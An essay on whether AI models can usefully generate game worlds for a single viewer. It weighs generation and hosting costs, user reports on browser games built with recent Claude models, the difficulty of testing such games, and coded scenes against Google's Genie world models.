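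Games are a harder case because someone who asks for an enjoyable hour in Middle-earth may not know what would make it enjoyable, and has to spend the hour to find out. When people ask for a chart of their own data, they know roughly what a correct one looks like and can check it in a minute.

### What $10 replaces

No one appears to have estimated what it would cost to have a person build Karpathy's scene. At an assumed rate of $60 an hour, $10 buys ten minutes of a programmer's time, which isn't long enough to type 5,500 lines of code, let alone work out where everything goes.

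The best comparison with work by hand comes from METR. In March 2026, its researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 build simplified text versions of *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, two popular card games. The model's work cost about $20 for the first and $6 for the second. The researcher estimated that he would need two to eight weeks to build either game to the same standard. Some of his colleagues roughly agreed, and others thought a person could do it faster. At 40 hours a week and the same assumed rate, his estimate comes to:

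2 weeks × 40 hours × $60 = $4,800

8 weeks × 40 hours × $60 = $19,200

Even the lower figure is 240 times the $20 bill. But the bill doesn't include the researcher's time. He wrote the specifications, rejected the first *Balatro* because it was hard to navigate, and played each game for around two hours to test it. At the assumed rate, two hours of testing would cost $120, six times as much as the model's work on *Slay the Spire*.

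Critics of Karpathy's post objected that $10 isn't free either. One thought nobody would pay that for this scene except during the brief period when such things are still surprising. Whether the price is worth paying also depends on how often the model succeeds. If one scene in five is good enough to keep, each good one costs up to $50, and somebody has to watch the four bad ones. People might accept that for a birthday present, but probably not for everyday entertainment.

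Others pointed out that investors are paying for the data centres, so today's prices may be too low to last. They may be right, but so far the price of this kind of work has fallen. The same tokens cost roughly half as much on Opus 5.5 as on Opus 5.

Karpathy's claim that this is work "no one would ever do", as Benzinga quotes him, has exceptions too. One commenter noted that film-makers had already made a very high-quality digital Bag End. Another recalled a retelling of *Star Wars* that somebody animated by hand in typed characters, which people can watch over telnet, an old text-only way of connecting to a computer. The film-makers had an audience of millions to pay for their work, and the *Star Wars* animator presumably enjoyed making the animation. Karpathy's claim is strongest for scenes that would earn nothing and be tedious to build, which probably includes most scenes made for one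 viewer.

### Running a world costs almost nothing

Once a model has written a scene as code, the viewer's computer draws it without the model, so the scene's owner pays only to send the file.

The underwater scene that Claude Fable 5.2 made in November is a good example. Tom's Hardware identifies it as *Abyssal Garden*, by the front-end developer Maksymilian Dendura. He took inspiration from the demoscene, a community of programmers who make elaborate audiovisual shows, often in tiny files. The browser computes the scene's shapes and textures when the page loads, so the file needs only 96 kilobytes. A million visits would use 96 gigabytes of data, which would cost $9.60 at an assumed 10 cents a gigabyte, about as much as Karpathy's whole budget.

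Most three.js scenes are heavier because the library takes up space. One programmer's browser game was about 600 kilobytes, including 500 for three.js. The programmer used Claude models to move the game to a smaller library, which cut it to about 50 kilobytes. Its loading time on a mobile connection fell from several seconds to about half a second. Even at the original size, a million visits would cost $60.

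These prices weaken the case for generating a new world each time. If someone has already paid $10 to generate a good party scene at Bag End, another person can visit it for a tiny fraction of a cent. A private version is worth making only if it adds something the shared one lacks.

### What people built with Opus 5

Kobsik collected browser games and scenes that people had made with Opus 5 in the days before Karpathy's post. These are six of them, with what their makers reported:

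| Maker | Game or scene | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Shumer | Shooter in the style of *Call of Duty* | Everything on the screen is generated code, which Shumer published |
| Alex Ermolov | Snowboarding | No visual glitches in the first run, and the sliding feels right |
| Chetaslua | Roman siege weapon in front of a castle | A complete control panel, with more working parts than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 produced |
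| Pietro Schirano | Submarine game | The model made the objects, textures and music |
| Ryan Campbell | Kart racer | Playable on a public website |
| Pankaj Kumar | *Minecraft* clone | An endless world with 15 kinds of landscape, and both survival and creative modes |

This is an impressive range for a model that had been out for little more than a week. But the reports come from the people who made the games, and most describe what the games contain. Only Ermolov's comment on the sliding describes how a game feels to play.

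People who tried games from that wave were less enthusiastic. One said that none of them was fun, and that they had very basic controls, no interesting mechanics, the same cartoon shading and none of the small adjustments that designers make after hours of testing. Another agreed that the games looked great in screenshots and clips but were much worse to play.

#### A raccoon heist without a team

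Willison gave a fuller account of the raccoon game he made with Fable 5 that August. He ran the whole project from his phone, working from a game description GPT-3 had written for him four years earlier, about a team of thieving raccoons. The game worked on phones and had a consistent look. He liked the cones of light from the guards' torches and thought the simple jazz soundtrack felt about right. Carrying more loot slowed the raccoon down, and a slice of pizza gave it a burst of speed.

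But the other two raccoons just stood beside a dumpster as decoration, even though the description was about a crew. Willison called the game an impressive starting point but "not a good game". He had made quite a few games with AI by then and had found all of them deeply disappointing to play.

In GPT-5.6 Sol's version, which Willison preferred, the player stands on top of the rescued raccoons to reach the golden sardine. This idea doesn't need advanced graphics. Fable 5 could evidently build characters but hadn't given them anything to do.

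Willison wrote in August that so far only humans could design fun games. By October he had enjoyed making four games, which shows that his verdict was out of date within two months. But he was still playing them and asking for changes, so they don't show that a model can make a good game unaided.

### Why a good clip can hide a dull game

The METR researcher at first thought his two card games were mostly playable. Combat in *Slay the Spire* was easy to recognize, although the map was clumsy and some enemies behaved wrongly. In July he examined that game more closely and found moderate problems he had missed in March, some of which only an experienced player would notice. He said this fitted his impression that models' work often looks good at first and then "worse and worse upon deeper examination", while first impressions of people's work are usually more informative.

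This is a problem for anyone judging AI games from videos. People are used to assuming that a game with polished graphics was probably made with equal care in other ways, because a studio that can afford good artists can usually afford designers and testers too. But a model can produce polished graphics without anyone having designed or tested the game.

Adding features doesn't solve the problem either. When the researcher asked for complete versions of the two card games, the first attempt at *Slay the Spire* had obvious faults in how the player progresses, and the first attempt at *Balatro* had an interface so broken that he couldn't play it.

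A role-playing game that someone made in two days had the same imbalance. It had many quests and nine kinds of character, and one commenter put its cost at roughly $200. But it was barely playable, with awkward controls and random stutters when the player walked too far from the camp. The commenter noted that quests and equipment are easy to generate, whereas a human designer would spend much of their time deciding whether the characters suit the world and whether progress through the game is satisfying.

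#### Do people keep playing?

Reliable player numbers for these games are hard to find. A former game developer who read Karpathy's post suggested counting the people who play an AI-made game for more than 15 minutes, and knew of no game with even one such player. The developer also recalled a flying game from the previous summer that perhaps a million people had opened, mainly out of curiosity about how its creator had made it. The developer doubted that it ever had enough simultaneous players to rank among the top 5,000 games on Steam, the online game shop.

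These are one person's guesses, and the claim that nobody stays for 15 minutes is too strong, since Willison has enjoyed several of his own games. Steam's rankings are also a poor measure of Karpathy's idea, because a world made for one person can never have more than one player. The 15-minute test still works for such a world, because it has failed if the only person who wanted it leaves after five minutes.

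#### Who tests a game for one player?

Supporters reply that people can play the games and tell the model what to change. This works, but can take a lot of effort. The user whose simple game broke with every new request concluded that the only option was to scrap it and have the model rebuild it step by step under careful instruction. Another developer describes a 3D browser game with about 40,000 lines of code, all written by AI agents. It took more than 1,500 saved sets of changes, compared with seven for Fable 5's raccoon game, and four or five Claude and Codex sessions were usually running at once.

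That effort is small per player when many people play the same game. If testers spend 1,000 hours on a game that a million people play, the testing comes to 3.6 seconds per player. For a world made for one player, an hour of testing is an hour per player, and if that player does the testing, much of the surprise will be gone by the time the world is ready.

An automatic playthrough can reveal a blocked door without spoiling the story, but not whether the party is enjoyable. So the best candidates for worlds made on demand are those that need little tuning, such as a short animated scene or a place to wander. Because nobody has to win them, *Abyssal Garden* and Karpathy's scene avoid most of the problems of game design.

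### Who wants a world of their own?

Some of Karpathy's critics doubted that many people have a private world in mind. One said that AI can already make almost any picture on request, yet their friends hadn't become wildly creative, and most of the AI pictures they saw were in spam and company marketing. Another cited a common belief among game designers that players are good at saying what they dislike but bad at saying how to fix it. If so, a player who can ask for anything may not ask for what would make the game better.

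People also like to talk about games and films with others who know them. Several commenters thought this was a large part of the pleasure, and that the novelty of a world nobody else had seen would wear off in a couple of weeks.

But Karpathy's idea doesn't require everyone to invent a world from nothing. One supporter compared it to the *Choose Your Own Adventure* books, in which the reader makes choices at set points in a story. A player could pick a template, change the characters and influence the plot at certain moments. Another supporter expected groups of perhaps four friends to share worlds. That would keep some of the conversation while allowing a world too specific for any company to sell.

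People may also want things much smaller than a game. One programmer wanted an animation of the DeLorean from *Back to the Future* to brighten a product's documentation page. It took a fair amount of adjustment, including building a separate set of controls to get some of the movements right. The programmer enjoyed the work enough to turn it into a tool that animates film scenes from descriptions, and tested it on a chase from *Apocalypto*. The result was low in detail, but the javelins flew fairly believably. Few companies would pay an animator to put a flying car on a help page, so this is a good example of the work Karpathy had in mind.

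#### The view of a game programmer

In April 2025, John Carmack, the lead programmer of *Doom* and *Quake*, made a similar prediction in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted. He thought people would eventually get an interactive game from a prompt, but that dedicated teams would still make "far better exemplars of the medium". He also expected AI tools to let small teams do more and to bring in new kinds of creators. He thought it was an open question whether there would be more or fewer jobs for game developers.

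Carmack's view is compatible with Karpathy's. If a good team has already made the game someone wants, a version generated from a prompt will probably be worse. A prompt is more useful when no team has made the game because its only customer would be one person who wants to attend a particular party.

#### So much to explore, nothing to find

Felix Nolan's objection is harder to answer. In a TikTok video about AI and procedural generation, which Willison (2025) quoted that November, Nolan describes finding a chest of harvested organs in a generated world. He says this would have been interesting storytelling in a game that people had cared about making, but here it meant nothing because nobody had put it there for a reason. He thinks a large open world is worth exploring because somebody made everything in it on purpose.

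Karpathy's scene can be partly defended because the treasure in the tunnel comes from a rumour Tolkien wrote about, so a viewer who wonders about it can find an answer in the book. The book explains less of what a viewer sees as the world gets bigger. If a visitor can open every cupboard in Bag End, the model has to fill them, and the opening passage doesn't mention cupboards. To be faithful, a world generated on demand may have to stay close to the scenes its author described.

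### Entering the story

Karpathy's published scene doesn't test the idea of entering a story, because it plays like a film. Letting a visitor play a side character would be the easier next step. The visitor could walk among Bilbo's guests without changing the story or its timing. The model would mainly have to stop the visitor from walking through tables and walls, and make Bilbo's disappearance look right from any direction.

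A player who controls the protagonist can change the plot. If Bilbo stays at home, his neighbours have no disappearance to discuss, and Tolkien's text doesn't describe what happens instead. Ten independent yes-or-no choices would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. Writers of branching stories usually keep the number down by making the branches rejoin, so Bilbo might refuse one invitation and still end up leaving. A model could do the same, but it would have to plan the whole story as well as the scenery. The low scores for multi-step activities in *Frontier3DBench* suggest that this planning would be hard.

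Free conversation also makes the world more expensive to run, because the characters need a language model while the player is there. Suppose a neighbour's reply requires the model to read 3,000 tokens of story and earlier conversation and write 100. At Opus 5's prices, without caching, each reply costs:

3,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 + 100 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.0175

An evening with 300 replies would cost $5.25, over half of what Karpathy allowed for making the scene. Using a smaller model, or prepared lines for minor characters, would reduce that. But conversation would still add a running cost to a world that is otherwise a small file anyone can host for almost nothing.

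### Worlds without code

A neural world model can also produce a world on demand, generating each frame directly in response to what the visitor does instead of writing code for the world. The best known is Google DeepMind's Genie. Google only demonstrated the first two versions, then opened Genie 3 to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Starling Lab, 2026). Genie 4 followed on 27 October. Its features include sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion, according to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). Subscribers got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

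The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths:

| | World written as code | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before entering | About two hours for Karpathy's scene | Generates the world as the visitor explores |
| Longest visit | No built-in limit | About two minutes |
| Memory | The program stores every object's position | Objects and details can drift |
| Changes | Edit the code or ask a model to do it | Describe the change during the visit |
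| Looks | Often simple shapes and flat shading | Closer to filmed video |
| Where the computing happens | On the visitor's computer | On Google's servers |

#### The extra tower

Drift is the biggest problem for a game. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. That might not bother a film-maker trying out a shot, but it would bother a game designer, because players need to remember where they left things.

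In a three.js castle, an extra tower can't appear unless the code adds one, because the program keeps the same list of objects whether or not the visitor is looking. A neural world model has to keep the unseen part of the castle consistent with frames it generated earlier, and small errors can build up. Code can still put objects in the wrong place, as it does with the windows beside Bilbo's house, which float in the same wrong spot on every visit.

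*Keynote #9 Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, says Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes at a time. TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* reports that Google was more cautious at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, where it said the technology was still mainly experimental and people would continue to make the actual games. TechSpot also found it unready for professional game development.

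Genie 4 raises the maximum visit from one minute to about two, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). That is long enough to look around Bag End but too short for most stories. It may well be enough for the uses Google suggests, which are planning film shots and trying out early ideas for games.

#### Editing and looks

Kobsik pointed out in August that Genie 3 leaves the user with nothing to edit, because the world exists only as a stream of video. Genie 4 partly addresses this by letting visitors change the world with a written request while they explore it. But a designer who wants to make Bilbo's door ten centimetres wider and leave everything else unchanged is still better off with code. They can change one number and check that the rest of the file is the same.

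Neural models produce clearly more realistic scenes. Starling Lab gave Genie 3 a 1930s photograph of migrant workers and moved beyond the edges of the picture. The model invented the new surroundings, but they looked like more documentation of the same place. Karpathy's scene, with its faceted shapes and floating windows, would not pass for a photograph. Some people prefer that, including one viewer who found such procedural scenes charming and hyper-realistic ones uncanny.

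#### Which is cheaper?

With code, most of the cost comes before the first visit. With a neural world model, the servers have to generate new frames for as long as somebody is there. At Genie 3's frame rate, a two-minute visit needs 2,880 of them. Suppose this costs 5 cents a minute, a made-up figure. A coded world that costs $10 to make and almost nothing to run becomes cheaper after:

$10 / $0.05 per minute = 200 minutes

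That is 100 visits of two minutes each. A single visit of that length would cost 10 cents with the neural model. If the real figures are close to these, a neural model is better suited to Karpathy's idea of a world for one person and one occasion, because it is cheaper and few people who want a world this evening will wait two hours for it. Code is better suited to a world that somebody wants to keep, share or spend an evening in.

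#### Combining the two

The two methods can also work together. One commenter suggested having a language model build a rough 3D scene in which each colour stands for something, such as magenta for water and purple for a character's face. An image model would then paint a realistic picture over it. The code would store facts such as how many towers the castle has, and the image model would fill in details such as the look of the stone.

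Painting each frame separately could make the stone change as the visitor walks past, so the image model would need some memory. It would need to store less than Genie does, because the code would already fix the position of every wall. Running the image model would also add a cost for every minute of play. And it would paint whatever the code gave it, so Bilbo's windows could look like real glass but still hang in the air beside the house.
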